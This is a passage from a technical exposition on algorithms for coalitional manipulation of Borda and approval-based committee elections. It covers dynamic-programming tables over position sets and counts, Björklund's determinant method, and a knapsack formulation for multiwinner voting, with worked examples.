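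DT(C, Z₁, …, Z_t)

is true if the manipulators can place the rivals in C so that these rivals fill exactly the positions Z_i in each vote i and none of them exceeds its capacity. The coalition can succeed exactly when the entry with all rivals in C and all m positions in every Z_i is true.

The algorithm starts with single rivals. If the manipulators have weights w₁, …, w_t, then DT({c}, {z₁}, …, {z_t}) is true exactly when

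w₁z₁ + … + w_t z_t ≤ g(c).

It then moves on to sets of two rivals, three rivals and so on. For a larger set C, the entry is true exactly when there are a rival c in C and positions z₁ in Z₁, …, z_t in Z_t such that both of these entries are true:

- DT({c}, {z₁}, …, {z_t}), so c can take these positions;
- DT(C∖{c}, Z₁∖{z₁}, …, Z_t∖{z_t}), so the other rivals in C can fill the rest.

The recurrence is correct because the rivals affect one another only by occupying positions. If both smaller entries are true, the two partial arrangements use different positions and different rivals, so together they form an arrangement for C. Conversely, an arrangement for C places each rival c in some position in each vote. Removing c leaves an arrangement of the others that fills exactly the remaining positions, without changing their totals.

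An entry consists of t + 1 sets, each with at most 2^m possibilities, so the table has at most 2^((t+1)m) entries. For each entry the algorithm tries at most m^(t+1) combinations of a rival and t positions, so the running time is O*((m·2^m)^(t+1)). For two manipulators this is O*(8^m), since the factor m^3 is polynomial.

The bound on the number of entries is loose because it also counts combinations of sets that differ in size. In the four-vote election, two manipulators face three rivals, a, b and c, with capacities of 1, 2 and 4. The bound gives 2^9 = 512 entries, but the table has only 56, with 27 for single rivals, 27 for pairs, one for all three rivals and one for the empty set. Of the 27 entries for single rivals, 18 are true. Three of these are for a, six are for b and nine are for c, whose entries are all true because the two manipulators together can give c at most 4 points.

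### Why large weights do no harm

The number of table entries does not depend on the weights, which appear only in the test that compares one rival's total with its capacity. That test takes t multiplications, some additions and a comparison, all fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

In the earlier example with manipulators of weights 3, 5 and 6 and capacities of 8 for a and 6 for b, there are eight ways to place a in the three votes, and five of them keep a within its capacity. Rival b takes the remaining positions, and it stays within its own capacity in only one of these five cases. If all the weights and capacities are multiplied by a million, the table of positions keeps the same entries and truth values.

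This does not contradict the hardness of weighted manipulation with two rivals, because the number of manipulators is now in the exponent. With two rivals there are 2^t ways to place a, one for each way the coalition can vote, so the table is no better than an exhaustive search. For many manipulators with small weights, a table of points is far smaller than a table of positions. For two manipulators and ten rivals, the table of positions is smaller, especially after the improvement described below. It needs 184,756 entries, while a table of points may have to store a separate vector for each of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible first votes.

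Apart from polynomial factors, the running time depends only on m and t. Weighted Borda manipulation is therefore fixed-parameter tractable for m and t combined, although it is para-NP-hard for each separately. Trying all (m!)^t combinations of votes already proves this tractability, but the table gives a smaller exponential factor when there are many rivals and few manipulators.

### Taking the rivals in a fixed order

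Yang and Guo include the set C in the state, as does Yang (2015) in *A Deep Exploration of the Complexity Border of Strategic Voting Problems*, but the algorithm doesn't need it. The recurrence allows c to be any rival in C, but testing one choice is enough, such as the rival in C that comes last in some fixed order c₁, …, c_m. This is because any valid arrangement for C includes every rival in C, and removing any one of them leaves a valid arrangement of the others.

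Suppose the algorithm starts from the final entry and always removes the last rival. The only sets of rivals it can reach are the prefixes {c₁, …, c_k}. There are m + 1 prefixes, compared with 2^m subsets, and the size of the position sets already determines which prefix is meant. An entry can therefore be written as P(Z₁, …, Z_t), where each Z_i has k elements. The entry with only empty sets is true, and for larger k,

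P(Z₁, …, Z_t) is true exactly when we can choose one element z_i from each set Z_i so that w₁z₁ + … + w_t z_t ≤ g(c_k) and P(Z₁∖{z₁}, …, Z_t∖{z_t}) is true.

Removing C from the state leaves at most 2^(tm) entries with at most m^t choices each, so the time falls to about 2^(tm)·m^t. For two manipulators, the base of the exponential in m drops from 8 to 4. The exact number of entries is the sum of binom(m, k)^t over all k, where binom(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from m. For t = 2 this sum equals binom(2m, m), which is 20 for three rivals and 184,756 for ten. With C in the state, ten rivals would need 38,165,260 entries.

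In the four-vote election, taking the rivals in the order a, b, c gives the following table. Each pair lists the positions filled in the first manipulator's vote, then those filled in the second's.

| Rivals placed | Entries | True entries |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | (∅, ∅) |
| a | 9 | ({0}, {0}), ({0}, {1}), ({1}, {0}) |
| a, b | 9 | ({0, 1}, {0, 1}), ({0, 1}, {0, 2}), ({0, 2}, {0, 1}) |
| a, b, c | 1 | ({0, 1, 2}, {0, 1, 2}) |

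The entry ({0, 2}, {0, 1}) for a and b is true because b can take 2 points from the first vote and none from the second. This exactly fills b's capacity and leaves a with 0 and 1, which is within its own. The other three ways to place b fail, but one is enough. The entry ({0, 2}, {0, 2}) is false because a could take only the two positions worth nothing, and b would then get 4 points, which is more than its capacity.

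The last row shows that p can win, and tracing back the choices that led to it gives the votes. For example, c can take the 2 points in both votes, b can take the 1 point in both, and a gets 0, so both manipulators vote p>c>b>a.

Success is impossible if the first manipulator casts the vote p>b>a>c, which puts a in position 1 and b in position 2. This table has a true entry with a in position 1 of the first vote, but none with a and b filling positions {1, 2} of that vote, so p>b>a>c drops out early.

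The order in which the rivals are placed does not affect the worst-case bound, but it can reduce the work. Only 8 of the 20 entries above are true, and an algorithm that works forward from true entries skips most of the others. In the order c, b, a, all 20 entries are true, because c can go anywhere and b has enough room before a is placed. Placing the rivals with the smallest capacities first eliminates impossible arrangements sooner.

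To decide whether p can win, the algorithm needs only the entries for the previous prefix, so it can overwrite older rows. Memory still becomes a problem. With two manipulators and twenty rivals, the largest row has C(20, 10)² entries, about 34 billion, which take more than four gigabytes at one bit each. Tracing back the votes requires more memory.

The factor m^t can also shrink. It arises because the algorithm chooses a new rival's positions in all t votes at once. The algorithm can choose them one vote at a time, trying at most m positions at each step, if each entry stores a number instead of a truth value. This number is the fewest points that the current rival can have so far, given that the entry's positions are filled and the earlier rivals have stayed within their capacities. The minimum is enough because any remaining positions that keep a rival within its capacity would also do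 so if it had fewer points.

The position sets still determine how far the algorithm has got, because their sizes differ by at most one and the larger ones belong to the manipulators who have already placed the current rival. There are at most 2^(tm) combinations of sets, so the total time is about 2^(tm)·m. With four manipulators and five rivals, each entry now has at most 5 choices instead of as many as 625. The stored numbers may be large if the weights are, but the algorithm only adds and compares them.

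Yang notes that his algorithms for Borda carry over to every scoring rule. The table can be much smaller for rules that give several positions the same points, because those positions are interchangeable within a vote. Under k-approval, a manipulator who approves p has k − 1 approvals left, so the table records only how many of them she has used. This gives k^t entries per prefix and at most 2^t choices for each new rival, so weighted k-approval with a fixed number of manipulators can be solved in polynomial time, however large the weights. Under Borda, no positions can be merged this way because each is worth a different number of points.

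### Guessing all votes but one

When the coalition is small, a simpler method is to try every combination of votes for t − 1 manipulators. For each one, the capacities are reduced accordingly and the greedy algorithm quickly finds the last manipulator's vote. This takes (m!)^(t−1) tries, each of which needs about m² checks. As with the table of positions, the number of steps does not depend on the size of the weights. The method also needs hardly any memory and can stop at the first success.

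For two manipulators the method takes m! tries. Factorials eventually outgrow every exponential function with a fixed base, but the base determines how soon:

| Rivals m | m! | 8^m | 4^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1.1 billion | 1.0 million |
| 15 | 1.3 · 10^12 | 3.5 · 10^13 | 1.1 · 10^9 |
| 20 | 2.4 · 10^18 | 1.2 · 10^18 | 1.1 · 10^12 |
| 25 | 1.6 · 10^25 | 3.8 · 10^22 | 1.1 · 10^15 |

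Ignoring polynomial factors, 8^m is smaller than m! only from m = 20 on. Both numbers then exceed a quintillion, so the original table is faster than guessing only when neither method is practical. The prefix table is faster than guessing from m = 9 on, and with fifteen rivals it needs about a thousandth as many steps. The polynomial factors hardly matter in this second comparison, since the prefix table needs at most m² choices per entry and the greedy algorithm about m² checks per guess.

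With more manipulators, the crossover comes at a smaller number of rivals, because each additional vote multiplies the work by m! for guessing and by about 2^m for the table. The table's 2^(tm) is smaller than guessing's (m!)^(t−1) from six rivals on when t = 3 and from five on when t = 4.

These figures are for the worst case. If p can win in many ways, guessing may find one of them after a few tries, while an algorithm that fills the table row by row does most of its work before it reaches an answer. If p cannot win, guessing has to go through all the combinations unless it uses the capacities to cut the search short.

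### The question of Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger

In 2011 Betzler and colleagues asked whether Borda manipulation with two manipulators can be solved "in less than O(\|C\|!) time", where C is the set of candidates. Yang and Guo showed that it can, with a bound of O*(8^m).

Yang asks whether the problem can be solved in single-exponential time, which is 2^O(m) up to polynomial factors. This demands more than beating m!, since an algorithm that took m!/2^m steps would beat m! without being single-exponential. The table-based algorithm does both. Yang cites Vertex Cover as an example of how such algorithms can develop. An early algorithm took O*(2^k·k^(2k+2)) time for a cover of size k. Many improvements reduced the bound to O*(1.2738^k), and programs based on it have handled k up to 400.

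Yang also points out that the algorithm is single-exponential in m when t is constant and single-exponential in t when m is constant. The second result is less of an advance than the first, because m! is constant when the number of rivals is, so trying all (m!)^t combinations of votes is already single-exponential in t.

Betzler and colleagues also wanted an efficient algorithm that avoids integer programming when there are few candidates and an unlimited number of manipulators. A table of position sets is not enough, because each additional manipulator adds another set to the state. When all manipulators have equal weight, the algorithm can instead count how many of them have filled each position. For two manipulators, this also lowers the base of the exponential from 4 to 3.

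In the same conclusion, Betzler and colleagues suggested looking for useful algorithms in the literature on scheduling and matching. That literature already contained a faster algorithm for the two-manipulator case they had asked about. Call a triple (c, z₁, z₂) allowed if rival c can take position z₁ in the first vote and z₂ in the second without exceeding its capacity. The coalition needs m allowed triples that together contain every rival once and every position of each vote once. This is the three-dimensional matching problem, which is NP-complete. The weights affect only which triples are allowed.

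*Exact Covers via Determinants* (Björklund, 2009) gives a randomised O*(2^(n(k−2)/k)) algorithm for k-dimensional matching, in which the n elements form k equal groups and each set takes one element from every group. Manipulation by t voters corresponds to k = t + 1 groups, one for the rivals and one for the positions in each vote. With m elements per group, n is (t + 1)m and the time becomes O*(2^((t−1)m)) for fixed t. This is O*(2^m) for two manipulators and polynomial for one, consistent with the greedy algorithm. The best earlier bound that Björklund cites, O*(2^(n(k−1)/k)), becomes 2^(tm), the same exponential factor as for the prefix table.

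Björklund's algorithm uses no table of arrangements. For two manipulators, it can be understood by counting solutions. For each set X of excluded rivals, we count the ways to pair each position in the first vote with a position in the second and give every pair to a rival outside X who is allowed to take it. The same rival may take several pairs, so most of these assignments do not correspond to votes. Adding the counts for sets X of even size and subtracting those for sets of odd size eliminates the invalid assignments. An assignment that leaves out some rivals is counted once for every subset of the rivals it leaves out, and half of these subsets have even size, so its contributions cancel. An assignment that uses every rival is counted only when X is empty, so it remains in the total.

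In the four-vote election there are eight sets X:

| Excluded rivals | Assignments | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38 | + |
| a | 26 | − |
| b | 13 | − |
| c | 1 | − |
| a, b | 6 | + |
| a, c | 1 | + |
| b, c | 0 | + |
| a, b, c | 0 | − |

The total is 38 − 40 + 7 = 5. This agrees with the three winning pairs of votes found earlier. Two of them count twice because the manipulators can cast the votes in either order, and the third counts once because its two votes are identical.

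For larger elections, the counts are hard to compute. Each is the permanent of an m × m matrix, and no polynomial-time method for permanents is known. The permanent is the sum of the products formed by every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others, and it can be computed in polynomial time. Björklund therefore works in a finite number system in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in that system, so the determinant equals the permanent.

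The drawback is that solutions can now cancel each other too, for instance if there are exactly two. To make this unlikely, the algorithm assigns a random element of the number system to each allowed triple and multiplies the elements along each assignment. If no solution exists, the result is always zero. If at least one exists, the result is zero with probability at most m divided by the number of elements in the system, and the algorithm can make that system exponentially large with little extra computation.

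With two manipulators and twenty rivals, the algorithm evaluates 2^20 (about a million) determinants of 20 × 20 matrices, while the prefix table has about 138 billion entries. The algorithm also needs only polynomial memory, but it decides only whether p can win. To find the votes, the coalition can fix the positions of one rival at a time, run the algorithm on the remaining rivals and positions, and try other positions if the answer is no. With m rivals and at most m² pairs of positions for each, this takes at most m³ runs.

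## Tables that count filled positions when manipulators are interchangeable

When all the manipulators have the same weight, the algorithm only needs to know how many of them have filled each position, so a table of position sets records more than necessary. In the four-vote election, the entries ({0}, {1}) and ({1}, {0}) both mean that one manipulator has ranked candidate a last and the other has ranked it second to last. The two manipulators could exchange ballots without changing any total.

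Suppose, then, that every manipulator has weight 1. (If they all have weight w, dividing each capacity by w and rounding down gives an equivalent problem with weight 1.)

### The matrix of counts

As before, each position is named by its points, from 0 to m − 1. Let M[c][j] be the number of manipulators who put rival c in position j. These numbers form an m × m matrix with three properties:

- Every row sums to t, because each manipulator ranks rival c exactly once.
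- Every column sums to t, because each manipulator puts exactly one rival in position j.
- For every rival c, the sum of j·M[c][j] over all positions j is at most g(c).

Yang and Guo call the search for such a matrix Filling Magic Matrix. In the four-vote election, the votes p>c>a>b and p>c>b>a give this one:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Points | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
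| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With five rivals, the matrix has 25 entries, whereas a list of how many manipulators cast each possible vote has 120. Sixteen entries are enough, because the last row and column follow from the row and column sums. An exhaustive search over matrices would therefore examine at most (t + 1)^16 cases instead of (t + 1)^120. A table reduces the exponent to 5.

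### Every matrix comes from complete votes

Any set of coalition votes gives a matrix with these properties. The converse is less obvious because the matrix does not show which placements belong to the same vote, so a careless assignment could put one rival in the same vote twice.

A matching argument shows that suitable ballots always exist. Consider a graph with the rivals on one side, the positions on the other, and M[c][j] parallel edges between rival c and position j. Every rival and every position has exactly t edges. Any k rivals have kt edges in total, and no position can take more than t of them, so these edges lead to at least k different positions. By Hall's theorem, the graph therefore has a perfect matching, which pairs each rival with its own position and so forms a complete vote. Removing the matching's edges lowers every row and column sum to t − 1, so the same argument produces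 the next vote, and after t rounds no edges remain. Dénes Kőnig proved the underlying theorem in 1916, and Garrett Birkhoff published the decomposition in 1946.

In the example, one perfect matching puts a in position 0, b in position 1 and c in position 2, which gives the vote p>c>b>a. The remaining edges put b in position 0, a in position 1 and c in position 2, which gives p>c>a>b.

Different votes can produce the same matrix. If three manipulators face three rivals and every entry of the matrix is 1, the votes may be p>a>b>c, p>b>c>a and p>c>a>b, or the three other rankings with p on top. Both sets of votes give every rival 3 points, so the algorithm can treat them as one without affecting the result.

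The votes of a large coalition can be extracted in batches. If the smallest entry along a matching is s, then s manipulators can cast the corresponding vote, and subtracting s from the matching's entries reduces at least one of them to zero. The last round clears m entries at once, so there are at most m² − m + 1 rounds. With five rivals, even a million manipulators need at most 21 different ballots.

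Yang and Guo instead fill the votes from the highest position down and repair conflicts by swapping candidates between votes. Another solution of the four-vote election has the rows (1, 1, 0) for a, (1, 0, 1) for b and (0, 1, 1) for c. The procedure might begin by putting b in position 2 of the first vote and c in position 2 of the second, and then put a in position 1 of the first vote. Position 1 of the second vote must now go to c, which is already in that vote. The procedure swaps the two candidates in position 2, so c moves to the first vote and b to the second. Now c can take position 1 of the second vote, and the finished votes are p>c>a>b and p>b>c>a.

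Each exchange swaps the candidates at the same position in two votes, so it never changes the matrix. An exchange may put a rival into a vote that already contains that rival, and the procedure then makes another exchange at the rival's old position. The exchanges follow a path in a graph where no vertex has more than two neighbours, so they cannot repeat in a cycle, and their number is at most proportional to m.

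An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, describes a grid with a row for each manipulator and a column for each candidate, containing t copies of every score. It proves that if the column sums are acceptable, the scores can be rearranged within the columns so that each row is a valid vote. Counting how often each score occurs in a rival's column gives that rival's row of M, so the two results are equivalent. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules*, use the result to design heuristics that distribute the scores in any convenient order and construct the ballots afterwards. Yang and Guo use it to justify an exact algorithm.

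### Filling the table one rival at a time

The dynamic program places the rivals in a fixed order c₁, …, c_m. The state after placing the first l rivals is a vector T = (T₀, …, T_{m−1}), where T_j is the number of manipulators whose position j is already taken. The entry DT(l, T) is true if there are l rows, one for each of the first l rivals, such that every row sums to t, every rival stays within its capacity and the columns add up to T.

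Initially DT(0, T) is true only for the vector of zeros. For larger l,

DT(l, T) is true exactly when there is a row r = (r₀, …, r_{m−1}) of non-negative integers such that r_j ≤ T_j for every j, r₀ + … + r_{m−1} = t, 0·r₀ + … + (m − 1)·r_{m−1} ≤ g(c_l), and DT(l − 1, T − r) is true.

The recurrence is correct because, as with position sets, adding or removing the last rival's row does not change the totals of the earlier rivals. The coalition succeeds exactly when DT(m, (t, …, t)) is true, since the rows then form a complete matrix, which splits into votes.

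For the four-vote election, with capacities 1, 2 and 4, the table looks like this:

| Rivals placed | Possible vectors | True entries (T₀, T₁, T₂) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| a | 6 | (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) |
| a, b | 6 | (2, 2, 0), (2, 1, 1) |
| a, b, c | 1 | (2, 2, 2) |

Six of the 14 possible vectors are true, compared with eight of the 20 entries in the table of position sets for the same election. The final entry is true because c can either take position 2 in both votes from (2, 2, 0), or take position 1 in one vote and position 2 in the other from (2, 1, 1). Tracing back through (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) gives the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2).

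### The size of the table

Yang and Guo state a running time of O*(t^(2m)), based on t^m vectors T and t^m possible rows for each. This undercounts the vectors, because a count between 0 and t has t + 1 possible values. With a single manipulator, for example, t^m gives 1 vector, but each position can be free or taken, so there are 2^m vectors.

Replacing t by t + 1 in both factors would give (t + 1)^(2m). For two manipulators that is 9^m, which is worse than the 4^m of the position-set table. But this overestimates the number of rows, since the entries of a row must sum to t. Yang uses this in his thesis to obtain the bound

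O*(binom(t + m − 1, t)·(t + 1)^m),

where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to distribute t placements over m positions. For two manipulators it is only m(m + 1)/2, a polynomial, so the running time is O*(3^m).

Fewer than (t + 1)^m vectors can occur. After l rivals the counts in T add up to l·t, so the sum of each vector must be a multiple of t, and this sum determines l. There are ((t + 1)^m + t − 1)/t such vectors, which for t = 2 and m = 3 gives (27 + 1)/2 = 14.

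The binomial factor disappears if, as with position sets, the algorithm places each rival in one ballot at a time and stores the fewest points that rival can have so far. A vector T may now have any sum. If the sum is (l − 1)·t + i, with i less than t, the first l − 1 rivals are complete and the next one has i placements. To compute an entry, the algorithm tries each position j with T_j > 0 as the most recent placement, adds j points to the number stored for the vector with one fewer in position j, and keeps the smallest result. When the current rival has all t placements, the algorithm stores 0 for the next rival if the current rival's points are within its capacity, and otherwise marks the vector as impossible.

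The four-vote election shows why the smallest number is enough. Two histories lead to the vector (2, 1, 0) with one placement made for b. If a took position 0 in both votes, b has 1 point, and if a took positions 0 and 1, b has none. The same positions are still free in both cases, so the algorithm can discard the first history. Keeping the second matters here because b can take position 2 next only if it has no points yet.

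There are at most (t + 1)^m vectors with at most m choices for each, so the computation takes about m·(t + 1)^m steps.

### Comparison with position sets and points

If k of the t manipulators have filled a certain position, the position-set table has binom(t, k) separate cases and the count table has one, so the difference grows quickly with the size of the coalition. The following table shows the base of the exponential in m for a fixed number of manipulators, with the base for Björklund's determinant algorithm in the last column.

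| Manipulators t | Position sets | Counts | Determinants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 512 |

For two manipulators, the determinant algorithm has the smallest base in its exponential running time. It ties with the counting tables for three manipulators, and the counting tables have a smaller base for four or more. But the determinant algorithm also works when all the manipulators' weights differ.

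Even with two manipulators, counting makes the table much smaller. For twenty rivals, it has about 1.7 billion vectors, compared with 138 billion entries for position sets. At one bit per vector, the table takes about 220 megabytes, so the algorithm can keep all of it and trace back the votes. With m rivals, there are at most 3^m vectors, which is fewer than the m! votes to try for the first manipulator when m is at least seven.

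When there are many manipulators and few rivals, the natural alternative to the count table is the table of points. With twenty manipulators and five rivals, the table of points can contain up to 43 million vectors for each prefix of manipulators. The count table has 21^5 vectors, or about 4.1 million, and placing one ballot at a time takes at most about 20 million steps. Adding whole rows is slower because, although it uses only 204,206 vectors, it may check up to 10,626 rows for each, or about 2.2 billion in total. The position-set bound for this coalition is 2^100.

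The points table keeps an advantage when the capacities are very small, because it shrinks with them. Small capacities do not reduce the number of possible count vectors, only make more of the count table's entries false.

### Rules with few different point values

If a scoring rule gives several positions the same points, their columns in the matrix can merge into one, as in the position-set table. Suppose a rule gives 3, 2 and 1 points to the first three candidates and 0 to the rest. With p on top, the rivals' positions are worth 2, 1 or 0 points, and the state needs to count only the twos and ones already used. These two counts no longer add up to the number of rivals placed, so the state must also include l. The table then has about m·(t + 1)² entries, each with at most (t + 1)(t + 2)/2 choices.

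Ballots can still be recovered after merging. The merged column for the positions worth nothing sums to (m − 2)·t, and any division of it into m − 2 columns that each sum to t gives an ordinary matrix, which splits into ballots as before. The same argument works for every rule that assigns at most v different values to the rivals' positions. A merged count never exceeds m·t, so the table has at most m·(m·t + 1)^(v−1) entries. Unweighted manipulation therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed v, even with unbounded numbers of rivals and manipulators. This result does not cover Borda, where v equals m.

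### What the bound means for the parameters

The factor m·(t + 1)^m depends only on m and t, so unweighted Borda manipulation is fixed-parameter tractable for the two parameters combined, a result that position sets also give. Unlike position sets, counts also make the running time polynomial in t when the number of rivals is fixed.

When m is the only parameter, however, the bound gives only an XP algorithm, because it has t in the base and m in the exponent. Doubling a large coalition multiplies the size of the table by about 8 with three rivals and by about 1,000 with ten. This limitation comes from the table, since an integer program for the same matrix gives an FPT algorithm for m.

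The polynomial bound for fixed m also assumes that t is no larger than the input, which holds when the input lists the manipulators one by one. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, also consider a succinct format, which lists each ranking with the number of voters who cast it, written in binary. If the coalition size is also in binary, sixty digits can describe a coalition far too large for any table of counts, and the algorithm is only pseudo-polynomial.

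The table's size is single-exponential in m only when t is constant, because (t + 1)^m equals 2 to the power m·log₂(t + 1). Yang leaves open whether a single-exponential algorithm in m exists for coalitions of any size.

### A few distinct weights

When manipulators have different weights, the matrix of counts no longer determines whether a rival stays within its capacity. For example, if two manipulators have weights 3 and 5, a rival in position 1 in one vote and position 0 in the other gets either 3 or 5 points, depending on which manipulator puts it in position 1, but the matrix is the same in both cases.

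Manipulators of equal weight are still interchangeable with one another, though. Suppose there are d distinct weights w₁, …, w_d, and t_k manipulators have weight w_k. Give each weight its own matrix M_k, whose rows and columns all sum to t_k. A rival c stays within its capacity if

w₁·S₁(c) + … + w_d·S_d(c) ≤ g(c),

where S_k(c) is the sum of j·M_k[c][j] over all positions j, that is, the points c gets from the manipulators of weight w_k before weighting. The rival's rows in the d matrices must satisfy this inequality together, but each matrix splits into complete votes separately.

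The state consists of one count vector for each weight. For every new rival, the algorithm chooses placements in the ballots of the first weight, then in those of the second, and so on, again keeping the fewest weighted points so far. The sums of the count vectors show which rival it is placing and which weights it has dealt with. The number of states is at most

(t₁ + 1)^m · (t₂ + 1)^m · … · (t_d + 1)^m,

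with at most m choices for each. For given t and d, this product is largest when every weight has the same number of manipulators, which gives (t/d + 1)^(dm).

With d = 1 this is the table of counts. With d = t, every weight belongs to one manipulator, each count is 0 or 1, and the state records exactly which positions she has filled. The table of position sets is therefore the special case in which no two manipulators are interchangeable. Twelve manipulators facing three rivals show how the bound changes in between:

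| Distinct weights | Manipulators per weight | Base of the exponential in m | States for three rivals, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 2,197 |
| 2 | 6 | 49 | 117,649 |
| 3 | 4 | 125 | 1,953,125 |
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 16,777,216 |
| 6 | 2 | 729 | 387,420,489 |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 68,719,476,736 |

The number of states depends on how many distinct weights there are, not on how large they are. If twenty manipulators have weight 1 and twenty have weight 10^18, there are at most 21^6 states with three rivals, about 86 million. A table of points would be impractically large if the capacities were of the same order as the weights, and the bound for a table of position sets is 2^120 states. Nearly equal weights, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, still need separate count vectors, just as 1 and 10^18 do.

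In the earlier election with two rivals and manipulators of weights 2, 3, 3 and 4, the two manipulators of weight 3 are interchangeable, which reduces the number of ways to place a only from 16 to 2·3·2 = 12. Three of the twelve let p win. For two rivals and any fixed number of distinct weights, the table's size is polynomial in t, regardless of how many digits the weights have. So unless P = NP, hard elections of the kind that the reduction from Partition produces must contain more and more distinct weights as they grow.

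The number of distinct weights also matters under other rules. Hemaspaandra and colleagues study weighted manipulation under ranked pairs, a rule that goes through the pairwise contests from the most decisive to the closest to build a ranking. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for five or more candidates and takes polynomial time for four or fewer. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the combined parameter of the number of candidates and the number of distinct manipulator weights. Their algorithm solves integer programs, so it avoids the power of t that appears in a table of counts. For Borda, an integer program with one matrix of unknowns for each weight gives the same kind of result.

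## Committee elections: tables over candidates and satisfied manipulators

When several candidates win, a coalition must decide what counts as success before it can plan its votes. Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier (2019) illustrate this in *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* with a seven-member jury that picks two pieces of music for a university ceremony. Each member approves two pieces. Three juniors approve a film score and a piece of video-game music, two seniors approve two works by Mozart, and the other two seniors approve two works by Beethoven. The film score and the game music win with three approvals each. If all four seniors instead approve the same Mozart work and the same Beethoven work, those two win with four approvals each. But several pairs would beat the juniors' choice, and the seniors may not agree on which pair is best.

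### The model

Under ℓ-Bloc, each voter approves exactly ℓ candidates, and the k candidates with the most approvals form the committee. Single non-transferable voting is the case ℓ = 1, and Bloc is the case ℓ = k. There are n outside voters and t manipulators. No candidate plays the role of p any more, so m now counts all candidates.

Naming one target committee would be too rigid, because a coalition that likes twenty candidates equally and can fill ten seats has 184,756 equally good targets. A voter's ranking of candidates also doesn't always determine which committee she prefers. Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind (2013) point out in *On Manipulation in Multi-Winner Elections Based on Scoring Rules* that a voter who ranks a>b>c>d might prefer either {a, d} or {b, c}. They therefore give their single manipulator a numerical utility for each candidate, add up the utilities of the elected members,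 and ask whether she can make the total reach a threshold q.

Bredereck and colleagues extend this model to coalitions, where each manipulator has her own utilities. They combine them in three ways. Suppose two manipulators value four pieces as follows:

| | b₁ | b₂ | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manipulator | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Second manipulator | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The committee {b₁, m₁} gives them 14 and 6. Its utilitarian value is the sum, 20, and its egalitarian value is the smaller number, 6. The candidate-wise egalitarian value adds up the lowest utility for each candidate, which gives 1 + 4 = 5.

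The utilitarian value can rise even when one manipulator loses. In an election that Bredereck and colleagues construct, honest votes give the first manipulator a utility of 0 and the second 7, while the best joint strategy gives them 10 and 1. The second manipulator has a reason to take part only if the first can compensate her.

Ties for the last committee seats also matter. Candidates with enough approvals to be certain of a seat are called confirmed, and any who are tied for the remaining seats are called pending. The tie-breaking rule may follow a fixed order of the candidates, favour the manipulators or work against them.

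For the utilitarian and candidate-wise values, each candidate has a single combined value, so a rule that favours the manipulators elects the pending candidates in descending order of value. The egalitarian value allows no such order. In the example, the best single piece is m₁, which gives each manipulator at least 4, but the best pair is {b₁, m₂}, which leaves out m₁ and gives them 10 and 8.

With one manipulator, Obraztsova and colleagues solve the problem in polynomial time under ℓ-approval. Her vote can affect only three groups: the confirmed candidates with the lowest score, the pending candidates, and the highest-scoring of the rest. The algorithm tries every number of approvals for each group, at most (ℓ + 1)³ combinations, and gives them to the group's most valuable members. A coalition of t manipulators can give a candidate up to t approvals, so candidates may differ in how many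 they need.

### The utilitarian case: a knapsack of approvals

Consider an election with k = 3, ℓ = 2, three manipulators and 17 outside voters. The tie-breaking rule favours the manipulators.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approvals | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Combined value | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the coalition's votes, e, f and g win. The manipulators have six approvals and can give at most three to any candidate. If they give three each to a and b, the two most valuable candidates, the third seat goes to e, f or g and the total value is 17. They can get a higher total by supporting candidates who need fewer approvals to win.

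The algorithm by Bredereck and colleagues guesses two things about the final result: the lowest score z of any committee member, and the member ĉ with that score whom the tie-breaking order ranks last. Once these are fixed, the other candidates fall into three groups:

- Candidates who already beat ĉ's final result are certain members.
- Candidates who cannot beat it even with t more approvals are certain to lose.
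- Every other candidate needs a known number of approvals to join. This is z minus its outside score if the tie-breaking order prefers it to ĉ, and one more if not.

Suppose the guess is z = 6 with d as the weakest member. Then d needs one approval, and the coalition has five left for the other two seats. Candidates a and b need three approvals each and c needs two. Candidates e, f and g need one each, because they lose a tie against d, and h cannot win a seat. The task is to pick the pair of candidates with the greatest total value among pairs that need at most five approvals in total. This is the knapsack problem with a fixed number of items, with approvals as the weights.

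Let K(i, j, s) be the greatest value of j candidates chosen from the first i who need s approvals in total. If candidate i needs wᵢ approvals and has value vᵢ, then

K(i, j, s) = max(K(i − 1, j, s), K(i − 1, j − 1, s − wᵢ) + vᵢ).

The table below lists the reachable totals in the form "approvals: value".

| Candidates considered | One chosen | Two chosen |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3: 9 | none |
| a, b | 3: 9 | none |
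| a, b, c | 2: 7, 3: 9 | 5: 16 |
| a, b, c, e, f, g | 1: 0, 2: 7, 3: 9 | 2: 0, 3: 7, 4: 9, 5: 16 |

The best pair is a and c, with value 16. Adding d brings the total to 21, the best result over all guesses. Two manipulators approve a and c, and the third approves a and d. If all three had to cast the same ballot, they could raise the scores of only two candidates, for a total of at most 17.

### Placing the surplus approvals

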